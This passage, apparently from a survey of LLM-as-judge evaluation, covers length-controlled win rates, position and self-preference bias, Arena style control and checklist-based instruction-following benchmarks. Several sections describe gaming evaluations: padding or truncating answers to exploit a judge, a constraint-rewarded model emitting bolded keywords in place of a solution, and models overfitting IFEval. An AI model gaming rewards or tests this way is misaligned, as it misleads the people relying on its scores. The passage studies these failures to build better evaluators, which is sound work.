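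AlpacaEval's developers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, according to Klu, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones. OpenAI will shut that model down too, on 14 January 2027. An open-weight judge would avoid this problem, since users can keep their own copy.

The instructions and stored answers remain usable, as the 2026 study of baselines shows. A user can have a new judge model compare the stored answers with a different baseline, which gives new scores on a new scale. The software can also test the new judge against the original human verdicts, but those verdicts concern answers from models of 2023 and earlier, many of them small and weak. A judge that agrees with people about Alpaca's mistakes may not agree with them about the much smaller differences between two current models.

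## Preferences for length, position and a judge's own style, and how they are corrected

Replacing AlpacaEval's retired judge with a current model would make new scores possible, but the new judge may favor long answers, whichever answer comes first, and answers in its own style.

### How a useful signal stops working

AlpacaFarm's developers knew that their judge models favored long answers. They did not correct this because people showed similar biases in the same data, and length was somewhat informative at the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the human majority 62% of the time, perhaps because models with more knowledge also gave longer answers.

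The link between length and quality can break once developers try to raise the score. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65 of 100 comparisons. Developers then pad 30 of the 65 worse, shorter answers until they are longer than their rivals, without improving them. The longer answer is now better in only 35 comparisons, so the accuracy of always picking it falls from 65% to 35%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* opens with the general form of this problem, Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Dubois and colleagues found that once AlpacaEval had become a public leaderboard, models could exploit its judge's bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

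### The regression behind length-controlled win rates

The length-controlled win rate answers a hypothetical question: how often would a model beat the baseline if its answers were the same length as the baseline's? Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction from three terms:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = model term + length term + instruction term

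The model term is a single number for how much the judge prefers this model's answers to the baseline's, other things being equal. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions suit the baseline better than others. It multiplies the instruction's difficulty, which is the same for all models, by a number for how strongly that difficulty affects the model under test. The length term is

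length coefficient × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It equals 0.76 at one standard deviation of extra length, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three. Dubois and colleagues chose it because extra length should have strongly diminishing returns, and a linear term would give a single very long answer too much weight. The curve is also symmetrical around zero. If the model and the baseline swap roles, every term changes sign, so the two win rates still add up to 100%, and a model compared with itself still gets 50%.

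Suppose a model has a model term of 0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and the instruction's own term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The sum is 0.81, which gives a 69% chance of winning. To correct for length, the evaluator sets only the length term to zero, which lowers the sum to 0.2 and the chance of winning to 55%. Averaging these corrected probabilities over all 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

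A first regression on all the models together estimates the difficulty of each instruction. The evaluator then fits the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. But this means a model's length coefficient has to be estimated by comparing instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with instructions where it wrote less. If a model writes much more every time, there is little variation from which to estimate the coefficient, and part of the judge's preference for length may end up in the model term, which the correction leaves in place.

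Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters, the regression attributes the losses to short length and predicts that longer answers would have won. In a test with doctored GPT-4 answers, the win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. A mild penalty on large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected undoctored entries.

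### What the correction achieved

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to be as concise as possible or to answer "with as much detail as possible". The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Terse | Terse, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
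| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without the correction, one sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points. With the correction, the range is about 10 points, and Mixtral's score barely changes. The ranges for the other two models narrowed much less, from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the June 2023 GPT-4 and from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalized standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but it fell partly because the correction raised most of the scores.

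The June 2023 GPT-4 wrote answers little more than half as long as the baseline's, and the length correction moved it up 20 places on the leaderboard. Several preference-trained open models dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models exploiting the length bias, though the rankings alone can't show whether anyone did so deliberately.

Removing the effect of length raised the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data to see how much it varies, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold, and later comparisons have found lower correlations. Arena's voters also like long answers, and in early 2024 its ranking did not adjust for that. If the judge and the voters had favored length equally,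 removing its effect should have lowered the agreement. Since the agreement rose instead, the judge probably rewarded length more than the voters did.

Two simpler corrections did almost as well as the regression. Computing the win rate separately for longer and shorter answers and averaging the two gave a correlation of 0.95, but truncating bad answers could then raise a score by 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave 0.96, and truncation raised the score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression. None of these methods addresses manipulation in general, and answers unrelated to the instruction have reached high win rates even with length control.

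### When length is part of the answer

One objection to correcting for length is that a longer answer is sometimes better because of what the extra words add. A recipe that includes the oven temperature is longer than one that leaves it out, and a regression on length can't distinguish those words from padding. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages on a laptop.

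The study therefore added a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer served as the baseline. An answer over the limit lost automatically. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.0% for Llama 3 8B. Under these rules, padding no longer helps a model, but the judge is still biased toward longer answers. Because an answer within the limit is at most as long as the baseline, this bias now works slightly against the model being tested.

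To test the length-controlled win rate, the study also trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits. Changing the limits moved the win rate between 23% and 29%, so a developer could still gain six percentage points by choosing the right length.

Dubois and colleagues can reasonably reply that their regression estimates what the judge would have preferred if the same kind of answer had been as long as the baseline's. A model with a tight word limit has to leave things out, so its answers change in content as well as length, and a good evaluator should notice. They also state that comparing answers as if they had equal length is a simplifying assumption. Their reply accounts for some of the six points, but finding out how many would require people to judge the same answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* concedes that people may naturally prefer longer and more detailed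 answers.

Where the task allows it, researchers can make the answers equally long before judging them. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judge models compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. The researchers then had each model rewrite its summary until a word counter confirmed that it was close to a tenth of the article's length, and the longer summary's share fell to 57%. Asking for a length would not have been enough, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. This approach suits summaries better than open-ended requests, for which researchers would first have to decide how long a good answer should be.

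### Position bias

When the summaries were nearly equal in length, their order became the larger problem. Judging each pair in both orders, as MT-Bench does, also measures position bias without human labels. If the judge picks the same slot both times, it has preferred a different answer each time, so one of those verdicts must be wrong.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes position consistency, which is how stable a judge's verdicts are when the two responses switch positions, from preference fairness, which concerns how strongly the judge favours one position. A judge that changes its verdict on 30% of pairs could favour each position in half of those pairs, or the second position in all of them.

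In the study by Zarei and colleagues, between 24% and 53% of pairs got contradictory verdicts when the judge had to choose a winner. The worst result was no better than choosing at random, which would produce contradictions on 50% of pairs. The position a judge favoured depended mostly on the layout of the prompt. Judges tended to choose the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after. This held in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout.

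The strength of position bias differs between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of SummEval's news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Among pairs where the judge chose the same slot twice, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in 794 of 795 cases, GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 300 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106. Researchers therefore can't apply a correction from one judge or prompt to another.

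Zarei and colleagues reduced inconsistency by 44 to 65% by letting the judge declare a tie and asking it to reflect on each criterion separately. They describe this as a gain in consistency, not accuracy. A judge that answered "equal" every time would be perfectly consistent but would never identify the better response.

The standard remedy for position bias is to average the verdicts from both orders, which removes the unfair advantage but doesn't recover the information lost to the bias. Suppose a judge prefers answer A by 0.5 on the scale of the regression above, and being in the first slot adds 2. With A first, the sum is 2.5 and A wins 92% of the time. With A second, the sum is −1.5 and A wins 18% of the time. The average is 55%, whereas A would win 62% of the time without position bias. A still comes out ahead, but by less, so separating two close models takes more instructions. In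 the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first slot gives every model 50%. Averaging also doesn't correct a preference for length or style, since those features stay with the answer in either position.

A position term in the regression can recover more than a plain average because it estimates the effect of position directly. *DIAL* (2026) estimates this effect with a Bradley-Terry model, then separately uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the result with human preferences. Separating the two steps makes sense because a judge with no position bias can still favor the wrong responses.

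Evidence from essay marking suggests that correcting for order often makes little difference. In *LCES* (2025), the small model Mistral-7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts on one set of essays when the two essays in each comparison were swapped. Correcting for this raised the agreement between its final scores and human marks, measured by a version of kappa for ordered grades, only from 0.510 to 0.536. For GPT-4o-mini on the same essays, agreement fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658. Each score draws on many comparisons, so much of the order effect had probably cancelled out before the correction.

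People have position bias too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters favoured the model on the left in a new type of comparison, which interrupts an ordinary chat with one model to show answers from two. Voters also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each effect to its Bradley-Terry fit.

### Does a judge prefer its own text?

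If GPT-4 prefers GPT-4's answers, it may be biased, or the answers may be better. Early studies counted how often a judge chose its own answers, which could not distinguish bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) introduced the DBG score, which takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts an independent "gold" judgement of that answer's quality. The difference should be the undeserved part of the judge's score.

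Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in treating a judge's votes for its own worse answers as evidence of self-preference. A judge whose own answer is worse often didn't understand the question, so it may vote for the wrong answer out of confusion, whoever wrote it. As a control, the researchers replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and kept the opponent the same. They then measured self-preference as how much more probability the judge gives to its own inferior answer than to the other model's.

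The table shows their results on AlpacaEval's instructions.

| Judge model | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest of these Qwen models is the most biased by the older measure and the largest is the least biased, but the control reverses that order. The small model tends to pick bad answers whether or not it wrote them. The large model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes tend to favour its own answers.

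Over 37,448 comparisons on nine datasets, uncertainty about the question explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remainder varied widely. On AlpacaEval it was about a fifth of the effect, and in some cases it was negative. GPT-4, for example, was less likely to vote for its own inferior news summary than for another model's. The AlpacaEval labels came from a majority vote of three other judge models, so any preferences those models share with the judge under test would affect the result.

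Judges seem to recognize their own text mainly by its style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so the material contained no writing style. When the judges didn't know which model had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. An evaluator should therefore never tell the judge which model wrote an answer, though the judge may still recognize its own answers by their style.

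Self-preference does not always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three produced the same order. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. But it also gave GPT-3.5 a higher win rate, 28.9% instead of 19.3%, so much of the increase wasn't specific to its own answers. The five models were far apart in quality, and a bias of a few points matters more between close rivals. A judge can also favour another developer's models, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's in Han and Kim's comparison.

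### Style control in Arena rankings

Chatbot Arena applies the same kind of regression to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Arena fits one coefficient per feature for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

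Length had by far the largest coefficient in LMSYS's regression, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. With equally strong models and a normalized length difference of 1, this gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long. Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

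Style control has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). An incident a month earlier showed why it might be needed. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, and the platform then said that Meta had customized it "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version voters had seen. Goodhart's law applies to human votes as well as to judge models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the style-control regression to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

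The coefficients for length and style don't transfer well between settings. *RSI Arena* estimated the effect of length in two rounds of its own votes and got 0.169 and 0.394, with wide margins of error. For answers based on web search, Arena found in August 2025 that style had different effects and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry ranking while it studied those effects.

The regression also cannot cleanly separate one feature from another. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena. Bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, but 11.0% when it also included length and language. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation between Compar:IA's ranking and LMArena's style-controlled ranking from 0.768 to 0.808, while adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.735. These differences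 were too small to show which version was best.

LMSYS acknowledges that its data are observational and that length may go together with real quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step on a hard problem. In that case, the regression removes some of the quality along with the style. If people do prefer well-formatted answers, a style-controlled ranking of human votes estimates which model they would prefer if the answers looked alike, rather than which one they actually prefer. That estimate is more useful to someone who can change a model's formatting with a line in the prompt.

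Another approach is to ask judges about substance directly. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. It replaced the single overall verdict with separate verdicts on several qualities, including accuracy. This made judge models considerably better at penalizing factual errors but did not significantly improve crowd workers' verdicts.

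## Checking each requirement of an instruction separately

An overall preference reflects both whether an answer did what the user asked and whether people like it, and one can rise while the other falls. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained an open 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, with a reward for meeting constraints such as a minimum number of words. Its score on IFEval, a test of such constraints, rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. In one example, a model had to find the price cut that would maximize a flower shop's profit, using certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model, which had learned to prioritize constraints, produced a long string of those keywords in bold instead of a solution.

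Both scores were needed to show that the model had become better at obeying constraints, as measured by IFEval, but worse on AlpacaEval. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward for answers that a general reward model rated highly, they got a compromise, with 86.1% on IFEval and 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

### From an instruction to a list of questions

An evaluator can measure only whether an answer did what was asked by splitting the instruction into requirements, getting a yes or no on each, and averaging the results. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) did this for 500 instructions, which experts turned into 2,250 questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, such as whether every review is just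 one sentence long, which gets a no if even one review has two sentences.

The final score is the number of requirements met divided by the total number of requirements across all instructions. This gives more weight to instructions with more requirements. Suppose a model meets all three requirements of one instruction and four of the eight in another. The pooled score is 7/11, or 64%, but the average of the two instructions' own scores is 75%. A user who needs every requirement met would count one success in two, or 50%. IFEval reports both the pooled score and the share of prompts in which every requirement is met. In 2023 GPT-4 met 83.6% of the requirements but met all of them in only 76.9% of prompts.

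A checker can catch violations only of the requirements on its list. For InFoBench, one expert wrote each list and another checked it until both agreed. *XIFBench* (2025) used GPT-4o to extract the questions, and two people checked a tenth of the instructions. Automatically written lists may leave out a requirement, invent one, keep one that a later message has cancelled, or include one as vague as "your response must be correct".

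People also seem to agree more when an instruction is split into separate requirements. Three experts judged five models' answers to 50 of InFoBench's instructions, first with a rating from 1 to 5 and then with the yes-or-no questions. Qin and colleagues converted both into verdicts on which of two answers was better. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.284 for the ratings and 0.532 for the questions. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the experts had already read every answer before answering the questions.

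### What programs can check

A short program can check some requirements without a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each contain one or more instructions of this kind. The instructions come in 25 types, such as "write 450 to 500 words", "refrain from the use of any commas" or a demand for output in JSON, a data format. The program's results aren't biased toward long answers or a particular model's style, and they are always the same for the same text.

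IFEval's program can still misjudge an answer. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. IFEval therefore also reports a loose score. The program tests eight versions of the answer: the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these. It accepts the answer if any version passes. This can wrongly accept an answer that is slightly over a word limit, because removing the first line shortens it. The loose score raised GPT-4's result on individual constraints only from 83.6% to 85.4%.

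A program cannot check most of the requirements that people care about. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of a requirement whose standard is unclear. Other requirements are objective but hard to locate in the text. To check that an answer gives ten titles of at most eight words each, a program first has to identify the titles. A constraint checker of this kind also would not detect that the flower-shop response contains no answer.

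Models can also overfit to a fixed set of checks. By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with as few as two billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, for a successor called IFBench. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. Many models had apparently learned to follow IFEval's constraints rather than constraints in general.

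*VerIF* (2025) produced rewards for training by using programs to check the constraints they can verify and a judge model to check the rest. Without the judge model, the trained model's IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 74.7%, and its score on CFBench, which covers a broader range of constraints, fell from 72% to 59%. Without the programs, the IFEval score fell to 76.2%, but the CFBench score stayed about the same, at 73%.

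### Judge models as checkers

A judge model can answer any question on the list, including whether a tone is respectful. In other evaluators, such as WildBench, the judge uses a checklist only as an aid to reaching an overall verdict. In InFoBench, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three experts on 89% of questions, while the majority of three crowd workers agreed with the experts on 84%. GPT-4 cost $19.40 for the 50 instructions, the crowd workers $187.50 and the experts $1,416.

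GPT-4 judges single requirements with 89% accuracy, but it is less accurate at comparing two answers, because each comparison combines several verdicts. An average instruction in InFoBench has 4.5 requirements, so comparing two answers takes nine verdicts. If errors were independent, all nine would be right only 35% of the time (0.89 to the ninth power). Many errors cancel or don't change the result, and GPT-4 matched the experts' win, loss or tie in 59% of comparisons. In nearly all the others, either GPT-4's verdicts or the experts' produced a tie, but not both. GPT-4 reversed the experts' order in only 3% of comparisons, compared with 13.7% for the crowd workers.

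In InFoBench, Qin and colleagues ask only whether an answer meets the requirements stated in the instruction, not whether it is true or harmless, so a well-formatted answer full of invented facts could get full marks.

### IF-RewardBench

Fifty instructions are too few to find out where judges fail. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models, with a human-verified list of requirements for each instruction. There are 393 single requests, 202 instructions from longer conversations, and 247 with a system prompt, which is a set of standing rules that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. When a program could not check a requirement, two annotators marked whether each answer followed it, and an inspector settled their disagreements. All the answers to an instruction come from the same model, which keeps differences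 in writing style small.

Wen and colleagues then turned the labels into preferences between answers. They kept a preference only if one answer did at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. Take an invented request for a kettle advertisement with four requirements:

| Requirement | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
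| Friendly tone | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions the price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the word "best" | No | No | Yes |
| Share met | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A is better than B because it has a friendlier tone and matches B on every other requirement. C is better than B because it avoids the forbidden word. There is no preference between A and C, since each meets a requirement that the other violates, and the labels don't record whether the user cares more about tone or about the word. If C had also left out the price, its share of requirements met would drop to 0.50, but there would still be no preference between A and C. Withholding a preference in such cases makes the remaining preferences more trustworthy than a comparison of averages, but it leaves out many trade-offs that real users face.

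Two annotators rechecked each preference, and Wen and colleagues kept it only if both agreed that it was correct and unambiguous. This left 9,145 preferences, or 71.2%. The better answer is the longer one in 49.35% of them, so favouring longer answers doesn't help a judge.

The judge models did two tasks. In one, they got the list of requirements and marked whether an answer followed each one. The share marked as followed was the answer's score. In the other, they compared whole answers without the list. The table shows the results for some of the 22 judges. F1 combines two percentages into one number: the share of requirements a judge puts in a class that belong there, and the share of requirements belonging in that class that the judge finds. Tau here applies to the ranking of answers to one instruction, not the ranking of whole models.

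| Judge | F1, met | F1, violated | Tau, by requirement | Tau, overall comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |

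The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored well below people, and no open general model scored above 0.422. Dedicated reward models, which can only compare whole answers, did far worse, with the best scoring 0.133. Predicting what people like is evidently a poor way to judge whether an answer followed its instructions.

### Why violations go unnoticed

Gemini 3 Pro has an F1 of 0.909 on met requirements but only 0.681 on violated ones, and people show a gap as well. Some of Gemini's gap arises because the answers meet 74.6% of their requirements, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class. A judge that was right 90% of the time on both classes would score 0.93 on met requirements and 0.82 on violated ones.

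The rest comes mostly from missed violations. The two F1 values and the share of met requirements show roughly how often a judge made each kind of mistake. The estimates are approximate because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 over instructions. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 40% of violations and wrongly flagged about 5% of met requirements. People missed about a third of violations and also wrongly flagged about 5% of met requirements. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed more than 60% of violations. A judge that always said yes would score about 0.85 on met requirements, slightly more than Llama 3.3 70B did, so a high F1 on met requirements is little evidence that a judge is accurate.

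Missed violations also explain the low values of tau. If the judge in the kettle example overlooks the unfriendly tone of answer B but gets everything else right, B's score rises to 0.75, the same as A's and C's, and both preferences become ties. Every preference in IF-RewardBench depends on at least one violation in the worse answer, so a judge that misses violations turns preferences into ties.

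Automatic judges had the most trouble with requirements about situation (such as playing Churchill near the end of the Second World War) and style, and the gap between them and people was also widest on these. They did better on numbers and format. Requirements that apply in sequence, or only under some condition, were harder to judge than single requirements or a plain list. Answers from stronger models were harder to rank, which is a problem for anyone testing a new model.

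### Does the list beat an overall comparison?

Every general model that did both tasks ranked answers better with the list than without it. The advantage was greatest where the instruction didn't make clear which requirements counted. In one example, the system prompt requires one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single ones. The system prompt should take precedence, but when judges compared whole answers, many preferred the one that obeyed the user. On a group of such conflicts, GLM-4.6 had a tau of −0.57, far worse than guessing. The list removes this problem because it contains only the requirements that apply, so whoever wrote it has already done part of the judging.

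The comparison also favours the list because the human preferences come from the same requirements that the judges mark. A more practical test gave a less clear result. Wen and colleagues generated eight answers to each of 300 new instructions and had judges pick the best. The answers GPT-5 mini chose met 83.8% of requirements when it used the list and 85.7% when it compared whole answers. Comparing whole answers did better for eight of the twelve general models, usually by one or two percentage points. Ties may be the reason, because a lenient judge gives several answers full marks on the list, and the study then used the average quality of the tied answers. Comparing answers directly can still separate them.

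### Results with later judge models

More recent judges do much better in some settings. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 individual requirements for long research reports and for the step-by-step records of coding agents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge passes and the share of violated requirements that it flags. A judge that always says yes scores 50%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7% and people 94.5%. On coding records, which are about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and people 90.5%.

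These figures don't contradict IF-RewardBench. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on subjective preference or lacked a fixed reference, which excluded most of the style and situation requirements that judges handled worst. They also asked about one requirement at a time, while Wen and colleagues had judges mark the whole list in a single pass to save money. Putting four or five requirements into one query lowered every tested model's score on coding records, often by more than ten points, but made little difference on research reports.

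In the remaining errors, judges either accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. In one case, the requirement was to keep the hidden instructions private. A coding assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but told the user about the hidden rule behind the refusal, and the judge passed the answer because the assistant had protected the key. The three strongest judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average, so a second judge from another developer could catch many of the first judge's mistakes. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict also helped, but further votes added little.

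Even 2026 models have trouble recognising partial compliance with ordinary instructions. For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 requirements as met, partly met or violated. One answer partly met a requirement to avoid the letter e in two sentences, because only the second sentence broke the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labels most often, at 85.8%. But 555 of the requirements were met, so marking every requirement as met would have scored 85.0%, and eight of the eleven judge set-ups scored lower. Judges most often marked partly met requirements as met.

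*CompliBench* (2026), which tests whether judges notice when a dialogue system breaks its guidelines, also found that the main weakness of most judges, including GPT-5, was missing violations. *SEQUOR* (2026) found instead that all four of its candidate judges detected violations more easily than compliance. The results probably differ because SEQUOR's violations came from models told to break the constraint, and a deliberate violation is likely to be more obvious than a near miss by a model trying to comply.

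*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when a model clarified the criteria without seeing human labels, judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them were correct.

### Writing "Yes" or reading its probability

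A yes-or-no question brings back the choice between a written verdict and a probability. An evaluator can let the judge write "Yes" or "No", or it can read the probabilities of the two words as the next token and compute

margin = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The requirement counts as met if the margin is positive. The size of the margin also gives a finer score than met or not met. For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the margin is ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69, which converts to a 67% chance that the requirement is met.

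*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on small Qwen3 models. It also tested a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the judge model's internal activations. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for met and violated criteria, on answers to science questions.

| Judge model | Written verdict | Yes and No probabilities | Probe |
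|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Using the judge's probabilities worked better than using its written verdicts at every model size, and again on a second collection with more general requests. If both methods had used the same prompt and the judge had always written the more probable of the two words, the verdicts would have been the same. The gap must therefore come from differences in the prompts, from how the models generated their replies, or from replies without a usable verdict.

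Fine-tuning on example verdicts reversed the ranking of the two methods for the 1.7B model. Its written verdicts rose to 0.708, while its probabilities reached only 0.520. Probabilities still scored higher for the fine-tuned 4B and 8B models. A user who can read the probabilities should therefore usually use them with an untuned small model, but test both methods after any further training.

The written verdicts were wrong mainly because they were too lenient. With the 1.7B model, 33.7% of all verdicts accepted a criterion that the reference labels marked as unmet, and only 4.2% rejected one that was met. For example, one answer included the fact that stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, but not that fusion converts mass into energy, which the criterion also required. The judge still marked the criterion as met. The probe made far fewer mistakes of this kind, though it needs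 labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

All these labels came from GPT-4o, so the table measures agreement with another judge model. A human annotator checked 600 verdicts from the second collection and agreed with GPT-4o 90.9% of the time, with criteria weighted by importance. Most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. Only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so part of its lead over the other two methods in the table may come from learning GPT-4o's labeling patterns.

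## Evaluators compared on the same human labels

GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, 69% on AlpacaEval's instructions, 66.5% on PandaLM's test set and 89% on InFoBench's yes-or-no questions. The studies treated ties differently, used different prompts and versions of GPT-4, and took their labels from crowd workers in some cases and experts in others. An evaluator with 75% agreement in one paper may therefore be worse than one with 65% in another.

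A fair comparison keeps the instructions, answers and human labels fixed and changes only the evaluator. Several studies since 2023 have done this, and their results depend heavily on which labels they used.

### Attractive wrong answers

Many human votes reflect little more than taste. For example, one instruction in AlpacaFarm's data asks for a yes-or-no question. The response "Did you have lunch today?" is labeled as better than "Did you attend the meeting?", and an evaluator could match that label only by luck.

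Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It is a set of 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. They took 100 "Natural" pairs from existing collections and edited them until one answer was objectively better. The other 319 pairs, called "Adversarial", mostly pair a plain correct answer with an attractive wrong one.

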